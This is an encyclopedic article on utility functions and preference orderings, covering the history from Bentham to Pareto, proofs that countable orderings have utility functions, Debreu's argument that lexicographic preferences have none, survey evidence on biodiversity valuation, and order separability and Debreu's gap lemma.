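# Utility functions and the preferences they represent: existence, uniqueness and whether anyone can aim at utility

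## Preferences, orderings and utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each option an agent might face, so that the options the agent prefers get higher numbers. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 50, 7 and 0. Economists use utility functions to model consumers and investors, and decision theorists use them to state what counts as reasonable choice under risk. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when suitable numbers exist and how much they can vary. Philosophers have asked whether a person could pursue utility as a goal, or whether it is only a by-product of wanting other things.

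### From a feeling to an index

In plain English "utility" means usefulness, as the philosopher John Broome notes in *‘Utility’* (1999). Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), narrowed the word to mean an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness or to prevent pain. He called pain and pleasure the "two sovereign masters" of human conduct.

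William Stanley Jevons, a founder of mathematical economics, adopted Bentham's definition of utility, with the proviso that a person's own inclination decides what is useful to that person. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he wrote, "To maximise pleasure, is the problem of Economics", and treated the utility of a good as what it adds to someone's happiness. He had no instrument for measuring it. *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics* (Palacio-Vera, 2025) quotes a passage in which Jevons admits that a unit of pleasure is hard even to conceive and proposes to compare feelings through the decisions they lead to, much as a physicist measures gravity through the swing of a pendulum.

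In the early twentieth century the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto replaced utility as a measured quantity with a scale of preferences. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, explained why. A person's conduct can show that they prefer one position to another, but it does not single out one set of numbers. Utility therefore became an index, in which an economist may label a series of ever better positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing the person does will favour one labelling over the other.

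This outline simplifies the history. According to Palacio-Vera, Pareto still thought that the economics of change over time needed the psychological notion of utility. Moscati argues in *Measuring Utility* that Jevons and his contemporaries understood measurement as counting units, and that the modern contrast between measurable and merely ordered utility therefore describes their views poorly.

The old meaning has survived alongside the new one. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, complains that economists use "utility" both for a person's good and for the value of a function that represents the person's preferences, and then slide from one meaning to the other. The theorems on the existence of utility functions concern only the function and imply nothing about pleasure or well-being.

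### Preferences and orderings

The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which holds when the agent finds A at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. The agent is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman would rather read A ≽ B as "the agent prefers A to B or is indifferent between them", because the relation describes an attitude and is not a judgment about what is good.

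The options need full descriptions. Hausman has no general preference between coffee and beer, because his preference depends on whether the drink comes with breakfast or on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn. An economist who left out such details would see preferences change with the time of day.

Weak preference is a *preference ordering* if it is *complete* and *transitive*. Completeness means that, for any options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

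Preferences are complete only if the agent can compare every pair of options. Indifference meets this requirement, because an indifferent agent has compared two options and found neither better. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, illustrates incomplete preferences with someone who wants to give an ice cream to whichever of two children will enjoy it more. Often nobody can compare the two enjoyments, and then the giver neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Elster regards this gap as a fact of life, not a failure.

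Transitivity can fail when someone follows a rule of thumb that seems reasonable. In another of Elster's examples, a shopper prefers one apple to another if it is better on at least two of price, taste and keeping quality. Apple A beats apple B on price and taste, B beats C on price and keeping quality, and C beats A on taste and keeping quality. The shopper therefore strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no apple is best.

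The options may be risky. A *lottery* is an option that yields outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a ticket that gives coffee with probability 0.3 and tea with probability 0.7. A sure coffee is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. Agents can rank lotteries as they rank drinks, and completeness and transitivity mean the same thing for both.

### Rationality as consistency

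Economists commonly call an agent's preferences rational when they are complete and transitive. Palacio-Vera traces this usage in economics to Lionel Robbins and Paul Samuelson in the 1930s; Jevons never described the pursuit of utility as rational. In the opening chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster describes a "thin" theory of rationality, which requires consistency among a person's beliefs, among the person's desires, and between both of these and the action they are reasons for. The theory does not cover where the beliefs and desires came from or whether they are any good.

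The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a woman strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and owns z. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap z for y, another to swap y for x, and a third to swap x for z. She then owns z again but has paid three fees. Elster thinks her readiness to accept offers that leave her worse off justifies calling her irrational more than her lack of a best option does. The argument assumes that she never looks ahead to the next offer. Completeness has weaker support. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank some alternatives, and suggests treating completeness as a boundary condition, since a person who cannot compare two options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons.

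Preferences can be complete and transitive without being selfish. A person may, for example, rank outcomes solely by how well strangers fare. Elster calls the confusion of rationality with egoism "a crude error". Under the thin theory, an odd taste is not irrational on its own either. In Hausman's example, Peter may prefer a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots, and this is a problem only if he also prefers being healthy.

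On this thin account of preference, transitivity constrains nobody until someone has fixed what counts as the same option. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Hausman points out that anyone can remove the cycle by treating "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different options. The same move would excuse every other violation of transitivity. To block it, one has to say which differences between options a person may reasonably care about, and that is a judgement about the content of preferences.

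### What it takes for numbers to represent an ordering

A real-valued function u *represents* an agent's preferences when, for all options A and B,

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

It follows that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B, and u(A) = u(B) exactly when A ~ B. Hausman illustrates this with Jill, who lists her options on lined paper, putting those she prefers on higher rows and those she is indifferent between on the same row. Completeness guarantees that every option has a row, and transitivity guarantees that no option needs more than one. Any numbering of the rows that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function for her preferences.

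Preferences that are incomplete or intransitive have no utility function. If u represents the preferences, then for any A and B, either u(A) ≥ u(B) or u(B) ≥ u(A), because any two real numbers can be compared. So A ≽ B or B ≽ A, which means the preferences are complete. They are also transitive, because if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C), so A ≽ C. The shopper with the three apples has no utility function, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

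It is harder to say whether the converse holds, that is, whether some function always represents complete and transitive preferences. Jill's method shows that one does when there are finitely many options. The method can fail when there are infinitely many, because the rows may be packed too tightly to number from the bottom up. Suppose the options are amounts of money, the agent prefers more to less, and every positive fraction of a pound is available. Then there is no lowest row to start from, and there are infinitely many rows between any two.

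### Countable and uncountable sets

How far the converse holds depends partly on the kind of infinity involved. A set is *countable* if its members can be arranged in a list so that each one turns up after finitely many steps. Finite sets are countable. So are the rational numbers, the fractions of whole numbers, even though they are densely packed on the line. We can list the positive ones in order of the sum of numerator and denominator, skipping repeats: 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3, 3/1, and so on. Only finitely many fractions have any given sum, so the list reaches every positive rational. Putting 0 at the front and following each fraction with its negative extends the list to all the rationals.

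The real numbers, which include the infinite decimals that never repeat, are *uncountable*, meaning that no list can contain them all. Georg Cantor's proof shows how to take any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, and construct another number between 0 and 1 that is not on it. The new number's first digit is 6 if the first digit of the first listed number is 5, and 5 otherwise. Its second digit depends in the same way on the second digit of the second number, and so on down the list. The new number therefore differs from every listed number in at least one digit. It contains no 0s or 9s, so it cannot be a listed number written another way, as 0.4999… is another way of writing 0.5.

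### A utility function for any countable set of options

The converse holds for countable sets: every preference ordering on a countable set has a utility function. If there are finitely many options, each can be scored by the number of options below it. If there are infinitely many, that number may be infinite for every option, as it is when the options are fractions of a pound. Instead, one can list the options, give them shrinking weights with a finite sum, and score each option by the total weight of the options below it.

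List the options as x₁, x₂, x₃, … in any order at all; the position of an option on the list has nothing to do with how much the agent likes it. Give the first option the weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and in general give xₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Then let

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n such that x ≻ xₙ.

The utility of an option is the total weight of all the options strictly worse than it. The weights add up to at most 1, so this total is always finite.

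Take four drinks, listed as tea, coffee, water, juice, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The agent likes coffee best, is indifferent between tea and juice, and likes water least.

| Option | Strictly worse options | u(x) | u(x) if the list runs coffee, juice, tea, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | tea, juice, water | 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/8 = 11/16 | 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 7/16 |
| Tea | water | 1/8 | 1/16 |
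| Juice | water | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Water | none | 0 | 0 |

Both columns of numbers put the drinks in the right order. The columns differ in the sizes of the gaps between numbers, but those sizes come from the arbitrary list and carry no information about the agent.

The proof that the method always works has two steps. First, if x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is strictly better than every option that y is strictly better than. Every weight in the sum for y therefore also appears in the sum for x, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Second, if x ≽ y fails, then y ≻ x by completeness. By the first step, every weight in the sum for x also appears in the sum for y. If x is kth on the list, its weight 2⁻ᵏ counts towards u(y), because y is strictly better than x, but not towards u(x), because nothing is strictly better than itself. So u(y) exceeds u(x) by at least 2⁻ᵏ. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y, which means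 that u represents ≽.

Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, illustrate a close variant with a bar of chocolate. They break the bar in two and put one piece on the first option, then break the remaining piece in two and put one piece on the second option, and so on down the list. The utility of an option is the amount of chocolate on all options no better than it. This includes the option itself and its ties, which the sum above leaves out, but either convention works.

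Any collection of options that people could describe in finite strings of letters is countable, since one can list the strings by length and then alphabetically. But economists usually treat both probabilities and quantities of goods as real numbers. Even two prizes then yield uncountably many lotteries, one for each probability between 0 and 1 of winning the first.

The proof fails for an uncountable set because the options cannot all have positive weights that total at most 1. At most two options could weigh 1/2 or more, at most three could weigh 1/3 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in turn would list every option, but an uncountable set cannot be listed. Some orderings of uncountable sets still have utility functions. For someone who simply wants as much wine as possible, the number of litres is one, though the possible amounts are uncountable. Other orderings have none,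 and the standard example is lexicographic preference, which compares options on one dimension first and uses a second only to break ties.

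## Why lexicographic preferences have no utility function

Suppose a drinker ranks bundles of wine and bread by the amount of wine, and looks at the bread only when two bundles contain the same amount of wine. Write (x, y) for x litres of wine and y loaves of bread, where x and y can be any real numbers from 0 upwards. The drinker's preferences are then

(x, y) ≽ (x′, y′) exactly when x > x′, or x = x′ and y ≥ y′.

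Lexicographic preferences are named after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Likewise, the drinker prefers (1.1, 0) to (1, 500), and (1, 500) to (1, 499).

These preferences are complete. If two bundles contain different amounts of wine, the one with more wine is better. If they contain the same amount, the one with at least as much bread is at least as good. The preferences are also transitive. Suppose A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Then A has at least as much wine as B, and B has at least as much as C. If A has more wine than C, then A is better. If A and C have the same amount of wine, so does B. Then A has at least as much bread as B, and B has at least as much as C, so A ≽ C.

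Giving wine a very large weight does not represent the preferences. For example, the function u(x, y) = 1,000x + y assigns 1,002 to (1, 2) and only 1,001 to (1.001, 0), although the drinker prefers the second bundle. A weight of a million fails in the same way when the difference in wine is smaller.

### Debreu's argument

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that every such attempt must fail. Suppose that some function u does represent the drinker's preferences.

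1. For each amount of wine x, the drinker strictly prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). The numbers from u(x, 0) to u(x, 1) therefore form an interval of positive length. Call it I(x).
2. No two of these intervals overlap. If z is more wine than x, the drinker strictly prefers (z, 0) to (x, 1), so u(z, 0) > u(x, 1). The bottom of I(z) lies above the top of I(x).
3. Each interval contains a rational number, because there is a rational between any two different real numbers. Go through a list of all the rationals and let q(x) be the first one that falls in I(x).
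4. Since the intervals do not overlap, different amounts of wine have different rationals. We could then list all the amounts of wine in the order in which their rationals appear. But the amounts are all the real numbers from 0 upwards, and Cantor's proof shows that no list contains them all. So u does not exist.

The argument assumes only that u puts the bundles in the right order, so it rules out jagged and discontinuous functions as well as smooth ones.

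Economists were slow to see that the existence of a utility function needs proof. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, quote Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn as judging that economists had taken utility functions for granted since Pareto and Irving Fisher, and that Herman Wold, in 1943–44, seems to have been the first to see the need for stated assumptions. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, still found finance textbooks treating completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist.

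Varma adds that a utility function may not exist even when options differ in only one quantity. For example, suppose someone wants to stand as far as possible from the midpoint of an endless line and, of two points equally far from it, prefers the one on the right. For each distance, the utilities of the left and right points would bound an interval, so Debreu's argument applies as before.

### What the argument depends on

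Debreu's argument uses only two quantities of bread, 0 and 1, so the drinker has no utility function even if the only choice about bread is one loaf or none. In that case (x, 0) and (x, 1) form a *jump*, meaning that the drinker strictly prefers one to the other and no option lies strictly between them. There is a jump for every amount of wine x, so there are uncountably many. A utility function would need a separate interval on the number line for each jump, but the line has room for only countably many. If the drinker can have any quantity of bread, the jumps disappear, because (x, 0.5) lies between (x, 0) and (x, 1). The contradiction remains, because the utilities of (x, 0) and (x, 1) would still bound a separate interval for each x.

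Restricting the wine has a different effect. If wine comes only in whole litres, this function represents the preferences:

u(x, y) = x + y/(1 + y).

The fraction y/(1 + y) grows with the amount of bread but never reaches 1, so no amount of bread makes up for a litre of wine. One litre with a million loaves scores just under 2, and two litres with no bread score exactly 2.

A utility function also exists if the amounts of wine are rational numbers, even though there are infinitely many of these between any two litres. List the amounts and give the nth one the weight 2⁻ⁿ, as in the construction for countable sets. Then let

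u(x, y) = (total weight of all amounts smaller than x) + (weight of x) × y/(1 + y).

A drinker who refuses every exchange of wine for bread can still have a utility function if bread breaks ties at only countably many amounts of wine. Each of those amounts has a positive numerical weight, and the weights add up to a finite total. Bread can add only a fraction of the weight assigned to the bundle's own amount of wine. Any bundle with more wine gets that whole weight, plus everything below it, so it always scores higher. No utility function exists when bread breaks ties at uncountably many amounts of wine.

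*On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) extends the argument to an agent who ranks bundles of two goods by some criterion f and breaks ties by another criterion g. No utility function exists if two conditions hold. First, f must give different numbers to different bundles of the form (r, r), which contain equal amounts of both goods. Second, for uncountably many r, some other bundle must tie with (r, r) on f and differ from it on g. For each such r, the utilities of the two tied bundles would bound an interval, and the intervals for different r could not overlap.

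One of Banerjee's examples fits someone who wants the largest total quantity and, among bundles with the same total, the most balanced one. The bundles (5, 5) and (4, 6) both total 10, and this person prefers the first because it is more balanced. Balance breaks ties in this way at every positive total, so this person has no utility function, even though neither good takes priority over the other. If the second criterion were the total again instead of balance, it would never break a tie, and the total itself would be a utility function.

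The intervals also appear in choices between gambles. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe an investor, taken from work by John Chipman, who minimises the probability of ruin and, among gambles with the same probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth. If at least two levels of wealth other than ruin are possible, then for every probability of ruin below 1 there are two gambles with that probability, one better than the other, so a utility function would need a separate interval for each such probability.

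### The break in continuity

Preferences are *continuous* if small changes in the options do not reverse a strict preference. Elster shows how lexicographic preferences violate this condition with the sequence (1.1, 1), (1.01, 1), (1.001, 1), and so on. If the first number is litres of wine and the second is the amount of bread, every bundle in the sequence has more than a litre of wine, so the drinker prefers each of them to (1, 2). But the sequence converges to (1, 1), which has the same amount of wine as (1, 2) and less bread, so the drinker prefers (1, 2) to the limit.

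A *continuous* utility function could not represent such preferences. Its values along the sequence would all exceed u(1, 2), so their limit, u(1, 1), could not be smaller than u(1, 2), but the preferences require it to be. Some discontinuous preferences do have a utility function, though. All the amounts of wine in Elster's sequence are rational, so the preferences of the drinker who can have only rational amounts of wine are also discontinuous, yet a discontinuous utility function represents them. An ordering therefore doesn't have to be continuous to have a utility function. The exact requirement is a weaker condition called order separability.

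An arbitrarily small change can reverse the drinker's preference only when two bundles tie on wine. The preference for (1.1, 1) over (1, 2), for example, survives any change of less than 0.05 litres in each bundle. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, call preferences *mildly continuous* if small changes never reverse a strict preference between options that differ in every attribute. They prove that a preference ordering on pairs of non-negative quantities is lexicographic exactly when it is mildly continuous, more of either good is always better, and a third condition holds.

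The third condition excludes ordinary trade-offs. Suppose a closed set of bundles (one that includes its boundary) contains both (1, 2) and (2, 1), and every bundle in it is worse than every bundle outside it. The condition requires the set to also contain some bundle with 2 units of the second good and slightly more than 1 unit of the first. The wine drinker's preferences satisfy this, because any such set that contains two litres with one loaf also contains every bundle with less than two litres. The condition fails for someone who simply adds up the two quantities. The bundles totalling 3 or less form such a set, but adding any amount of the first good to (1, 2) brings the total above 3.

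### Whether everything has a price

Blume and colleagues find that most economic theory of choice shares the idea that one can always induce a person to give up some of one commodity for some amount of another. They trace this idea, popularly put as "everything has a price", to Francis Edgeworth and see the continuity axiom as its modern counterpart.

Suppose someone likes both wine and bread and has continuous preferences under certainty. This person strictly prefers a bundle with an extra loaf, and still prefers it after losing a sufficiently small amount of wine, so they would give up some wine for a loaf. But continuity does not guarantee that enough bread would make up for any loss of wine. For example, the function x + y/(1 + y), where x is litres of wine and can be any real number, and y is the amount of bread, represents continuous preferences, but no quantity of bread compensates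 for the loss of a whole litre.

The money pump argument gives no reason to think that a wine drinker who will not give up even a drop is irrational. Because the drinker's preferences are transitive, any series of willing exchanges ends in a bundle the drinker prefers to the first, so it cannot end in the first bundle minus a fee. Blume and colleagues report an argument that economists may have assumed continuity more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way.

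But continuity is a substantial assumption. Uyanik and Khan stress its behavioural consequences, and they discuss a theorem by David Schmeidler that bears directly on rationality. The theorem applies to sets of options that are connected, which roughly means all in one piece, like the set of all bundles of wine and bread. If an agent's preferences over such a set are transitive and continuous, and she strictly prefers at least one option to another, then she must be able to compare every pair. So anyone who agrees with Hausman that reason does not require completeness, but thinks it does require transitivity, cannot hold that it also requires continuity.

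The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen started instead from what people need. In *Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (1954), he contrasted wants with utility and treated wants as a hierarchy in which some come before others. A person dying of thirst has no use for a finer house. According to Stahn's *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen* (2006), Georgescu-Roegen systematically rejected the Archimedean axiom, the assumption that nothing is infinitely more important than anything else, and relied heavily on lexicographic orderings, but did not complete the argument.

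A hierarchy of wants is compatible with a utility function if the higher want is either satisfied or not. For example, utility can be 1 if the person has enough water and 0 if not, plus y/(1 + y) for y units of housing. Water then takes absolute priority until the person has enough, and housing breaks ties at only two levels, enough water and not enough. A utility function is ruled out only if every further drop of water, however small, comes before any amount of housing.

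Elster thinks lexicographic preferences rarely if ever apply to ordinary consumption goods but can matter in politics. His example is a voter who prefers whichever candidate takes the stronger pro-life position on abortion, and compares proposed taxes only if the candidates' positions are the same. Such a voter refuses to trade a sacred value against money, but may still have a utility function. If the voter reads the candidates' positions in written platforms, there are only countably many possible positions, so the construction for rational amounts of wine works here too.

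### Very small differences

The usual complaint about lexicographic preferences is that they let a tiny difference in the first priority outweigh any difference in the second. The wine drinker would give up a year's bread for one more drop of wine, and Elster's voter would accept a huge tax rise for a candidate who was slightly firmer on abortion. Goswami and colleagues agree that the refusal to compensate is unreasonable mainly at the margin. This is an objection to what the drinker wants, and it doesn't show that the drinker's preferences are inconsistent, which is what the thin theory of rationality would require to call the drinker irrational.

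In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a repair in which the first attribute decides only if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the second decides. But small differences can add up to one that exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is half a litre of wine and the bundles are A = (1.0, 3), B = (1.4, 2) and C = (1.8, 1). A and B differ by only 0.4 litres, so the bread decides and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C has 0.8 litres more wine than A, so C beats A. The preferences form a cycle, so they aren't transitive and no utility function can represent them.

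Tversky tested the rule on gambles that differed in the probability of winning and the size of the prize, and found evidence of intransitive choices. According to Goswami and colleagues, more recent experiments have not conclusively supported that finding.

Rounding avoids cycles. If the drinker counts only completed half-litres, wine has whole-number levels and a utility function exists. A drop of wine can still outweigh any amount of bread, but only when it completes a half-litre, such as by taking the bottle from just under 1.5 litres to exactly 1.5.

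Goswami and colleagues defend the original rule for cases where small differences do not arise. When they wrote, Samsung's Galaxy A51 phone cost $479.99 in Canada with 64 gigabytes of storage, and the A71 cost $599.99 with 128. A buyer who puts price first chooses the A51, and would still choose it if the A71 became slightly cheaper. The buyer never has to decide whether to give up a large amount of storage to save one cent.

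People measure and perceive quantities with limited precision, so no observer could tell whether someone has exactly lexicographic preferences. Suppose a shop measures wine to the nearest thousandth of a litre and sells no more than 100 loaves at a time. Then the function 200,000x + y ranks all the available bundles exactly as the wine drinker does, because the smallest difference in wine is worth 200 points and all the bread together is worth at most 100. The same function also represents someone who *would* exchange wine for bread, but would give up only amounts of wine too small for the shop to measure. Lexicographic preferences therefore lack a utility function only over an idealised set of options with infinitely fine differences. Still, a model that describes quantities by real numbers includes those differences, and the theorem holds within it.

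### Survey answers about nature and health

Surveys offer only finitely many options, so they cannot detect the absence of a utility function, but they can show whether people refuse to trade one thing for another. Much of the evidence comes from *contingent valuation*, in which researchers ask people how much they would pay to bring about or prevent a hypothetical change.

Spash and Hanley (1994), in *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, asked people in Scotland to imagine that loggers were about to clear Crannoch Wood, a remnant of ancient pine forest, and that only a public subscription could save it. Each person stated the most they would give in a single payment. The interviewers then asked each person about either animals, plants or ecosystems: whether they had a right to protection, and whether that right held regardless of the cost to society.

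Of 198 members of the public, 148 (74.7%) said that the right held whatever the cost, but 102 of them had already offered money for the wood. Spash and Hanley classify the other 46, or 23.2% of the whole sample, as having lexicographic preferences. In a separate sample of 125 students, 68 said that the right held whatever the cost, and 53 of them had offered money.

The 23.2% figure is weak evidence for strictly lexicographic preferences. Of the 46 people, 31 had offered nothing because they thought the law should protect biodiversity, which is an opinion about who should pay. Someone who really ranked the wood above any amount of money would offer everything they had if a donation were the only way to save it. Spash and Hanley acknowledge this and suggest that some respondents may put a minimum standard of living first and wildlife second. Such people would offer everything above that minimum.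 The public's average offer was £8.01, against an average household income of £14,696 a year.

Many respondents were also unfamiliar with what they were valuing. When interviewers asked members of the public what "biodiversity" suggested to them, the most common answers included "don't know" and "haven't a clue". Spash and Hanley infer that the information in such a survey helps form people's preferences rather than just informing existing ones.

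A 1991 American survey by Thomas Stevens and colleagues, which asked about bald eagles, wild turkeys, coyotes and salmon, produced a similar figure of about 25%. Spash and Hanley report that 70% of the respondents gave answers that fitted neither lexicographic preferences nor the standard economic model. The lexicographic group made up 80% of the remaining 30%, or 24% of the whole sample. Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, note that earlier surveys had put the share as high as a quarter, but that these respondents are difficult to distinguish from people who place a very high value on biodiversity.

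Health researchers face a related ambiguity when they ask patients to choose between treatments that differ in several attributes. A patient who always chooses the shortest wait for surgery may have lexicographic preferences, or may care about nothing except the wait. In the second case the preferences are continuous, and the negative of the waiting time is a utility function. Goswami and colleagues point to a test that uses treatments with the same wait. A patient who cares only about the wait is indifferent between them, whereas a patient with lexicographic preferences chooses the one that is better in other respects. They add that some health studies have deleted answers that look lexicographic.

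## When an ordering has a utility function

The wine drinker with lexicographic preferences has no utility function because a utility function would need uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of the number line, and there can be only countably many. An ordering has a utility function exactly when it is *order separable*, meaning that there is a countable set D of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some d in D satisfies x ≽ d ≽ y. The rationals are such a set for the number line.

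If someone wants as much wine as possible, D can be the set of rational amounts, since a rational amount lies between any two different amounts. The drinker who uses bread to break ties has no such set, because anything ranked between (x, 1) and (x, 0) contains exactly x litres of wine, so D would need a different member for every amount of wine.

Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, traces the modern proof of this result to a theorem by Cantor on ordered sets. Garrett Birkhoff stated a version for ordered sets in general, and Debreu stated one for preferences. Hack (2023), in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making*, credits Debreu with the form used here.

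### From a countable set to numbers, and back

Suppose an ordering is order separable. List the members of D and give the nth one the weight 2⁻ⁿ, as in the construction for countable sets. Then let

u(x) = (total weight of the members of D strictly worse than x) + ½ × (total weight of the members of D tied with x).

If x ~ y, both sums are the same for x as for y, so u(x) = u(y). If x ≻ y, every member of D adds at least as much to u(x) as to u(y), and the member d that lies between them adds more. If d ties with y, it adds its full weight to u(x) and half to u(y). If d ties with x, it adds half its weight to u(x) and nothing to u(y). If d lies strictly between x and y, it adds its full weight to u(x) and nothing to u(y). So u(x) > u(y), and u represents the ordering. Without the half weights, x and y would get the same number whenever the only members of D between them were tied with x.

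Now suppose instead that an ordering has a utility function u. To build D, we first consider each pair of rational numbers p < q and add one option with utility between p and q, if there is one. There are countably many such pairs, so this adds countably many options. Each jump leaves an interval between the utilities of its two options that contains no option's utility. Two such intervals either coincide, because the options tie, or do not overlap, so there are only countably many of them. For each interval, we add to D an option whose utility is at its upper end.

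This D is countable, and it separates every pair. If x ≻ y and some option z lies strictly between them, there are rationals p and q with u(y) < p < u(z) < q < u(x). D contains an option whose utility is between p and q, so it lies between x and y. If nothing lies strictly between x and y, they form a jump, and D contains an option tied with x.

### Why there can be only countably many jumps

Suppose we treat tied options as one. If x and y form a jump, any member of D between them must tie with x or y. Each member of D can belong to at most two jumps, as the better option in one and the worse option in the other. Since D is countable, order separability allows only countably many jumps.

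An ordering can have few jumps and still lack a utility function. In *The representability number of a chain*, Giarlotta (2005) states that an ordering without ties has a utility function if and only if it has at most countably many jumps and is separable in its *order topology*. Separability means, in effect, that some countable set has a member strictly between any two options that have anything strictly between them. If the drinker can have only one loaf or none, the ordering is separable, because the bundles with rational amounts of wine form such a set, but it has uncountably many jumps. If the drinker can have any quantity of bread, the ordering has no jumps but is not separable, because no countable set has a member between (x, 0) and (x, 1) for every x.

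Requiring D to contain an option *strictly* between x and y whenever x ≻ y would be too strong. Hack points out that the natural numbers in their usual order would fail this test, since no natural number lies strictly between 1 and 2, although each number can serve as its own utility. The requirement would rule out every ordering with a jump (a pair of options, one preferred to the other, with nothing strictly between them), including any ranking of three drinks from best to worst.

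Voorneveld and Weibull discuss a weaker version of the strict condition by the economist David Sondermann. It requires a member of D strictly between x and y only when neither x nor y ties with a member of D. This is equivalent to order separability. If x or y ties with a member d of D, then x ≽ d ≽ y. If neither does, any d in D with x ≽ d ≽ y lies strictly between them.

### What continuity adds

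Order separability determines whether an ordering has a utility function, but not whether it has a *continuous* one. For example, the drinker who can have only rational amounts of wine has a utility function but no continuous one. Whether every continuous ordering has a utility function is a separate question.

Whether preferences are continuous depends on which changes count as small. If every two different bundles were at distance 1 from each other, no change would be small, so none could violate continuity. Every ordering would then be continuous, including the lexicographic one. Continuity can therefore guarantee a utility function only if the set of options, with its measure of closeness, meets some further condition.

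A *topology* makes closeness precise by specifying which sets of options are *open*. When distances between options are defined, a set is open if, for each option in it, all options close enough to that one are also in the set. Preferences are continuous if, for every option y, the set of options strictly better than y and the set of options strictly worse than y are both open.

Debreu's theorem of 1954 covers two kinds of topology. A continuous preference ordering has a continuous utility function if the set of options is either

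- *connected* and *separable*, where connected means that no two non-empty open sets divide the options between them without overlapping, and separable means that some countable set of options has a member in every non-empty open set; or
- *second countable*, which means that there is a countable collection of open sets from which one can assemble every other open set.

The set of all bundles of wine and bread meets both conditions. The bundles with rational amounts of both goods form the countable set, and the discs with rational centres and radii form the countable collection. In *Rethinking Arrow--Debreu* (2025), the theorem for bundles of finitely many goods is that a preference ordering has a continuous utility function if and only if the ordering is continuous.

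The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had treated the connected case in 1941, and its proof is short. Suppose x ≻ y. The options better than y form an open set, and so do the options worse than x. Every option belongs to at least one of these sets, because an option no better than y must be worse than x. Since the set of options is connected, the two open sets overlap, so some options lie strictly between x and y. The overlap is open, so it contains a member of the countable set that separability provides. The ordering is therefore order separable and has a utility function.

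### The gap lemma

This function may still be discontinuous. Suppose someone wants as much wine as possible, and let v(x) = x for amounts up to one litre and v(x) = x + 1 for larger amounts. The function v represents these preferences, but it jumps at one litre even though the preferences are continuous. It skips the values above 1 and up to 2. Subtracting 1 from every value above 2 closes this gap and makes the function continuous.

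Debreu needed a general method for closing such gaps, but his 1954 proof contained an error at this point. He noticed the error and corrected it ten years later (Ouwehand 2010, *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*). A *gap* in a set of real numbers is an interval, longer than a single point, that lies between members of the set, contains none of them and cannot be made any larger. The gap is open if the numbers at both its ends belong to the set. By Debreu's Gap Lemma, any set of real numbers has a strictly increasing transformation that leaves only open gaps.

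An open gap in a utility function's values, where the numbers at both ends are the utilities of actual options, doesn't make the function discontinuous. Those two options form a jump in the preferences, meaning that no option ranks between them, as when wine comes only in whole litres. If the preferences are continuous, no sequence of options on one side of the jump can converge to an option on the other, so the function can skip the numbers in the gap and still be continuous. It follows that a continuous ordering that has a utility function also has a continuous one.

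Subtraction does not always work as it did for v. Take the numbers from 0 to 1, delete the middle third but keep its endpoints, and repeat this without end on each remaining piece. Then delete the upper endpoint of every deleted third. Every gap in the resulting set lacks its upper endpoint and so needs closing. But the gaps have a total length of 1, so subtracting from each number the lengths of all the gaps below it would turn every number into 0.

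Ouwehand's proof avoids the trouble by assigning the numbers differently. It lists a countable set of options and gives the first the number 1/2. Each later option gets the number halfway between those of its nearest neighbours among the options already numbered. An option better than all of these gets the number halfway between the highest so far and 1, and an option worse than all of them gets half the lowest. If the list of wine amounts begins 1, 2, 1.5, 0, the first four numbers are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8 and 1/4.

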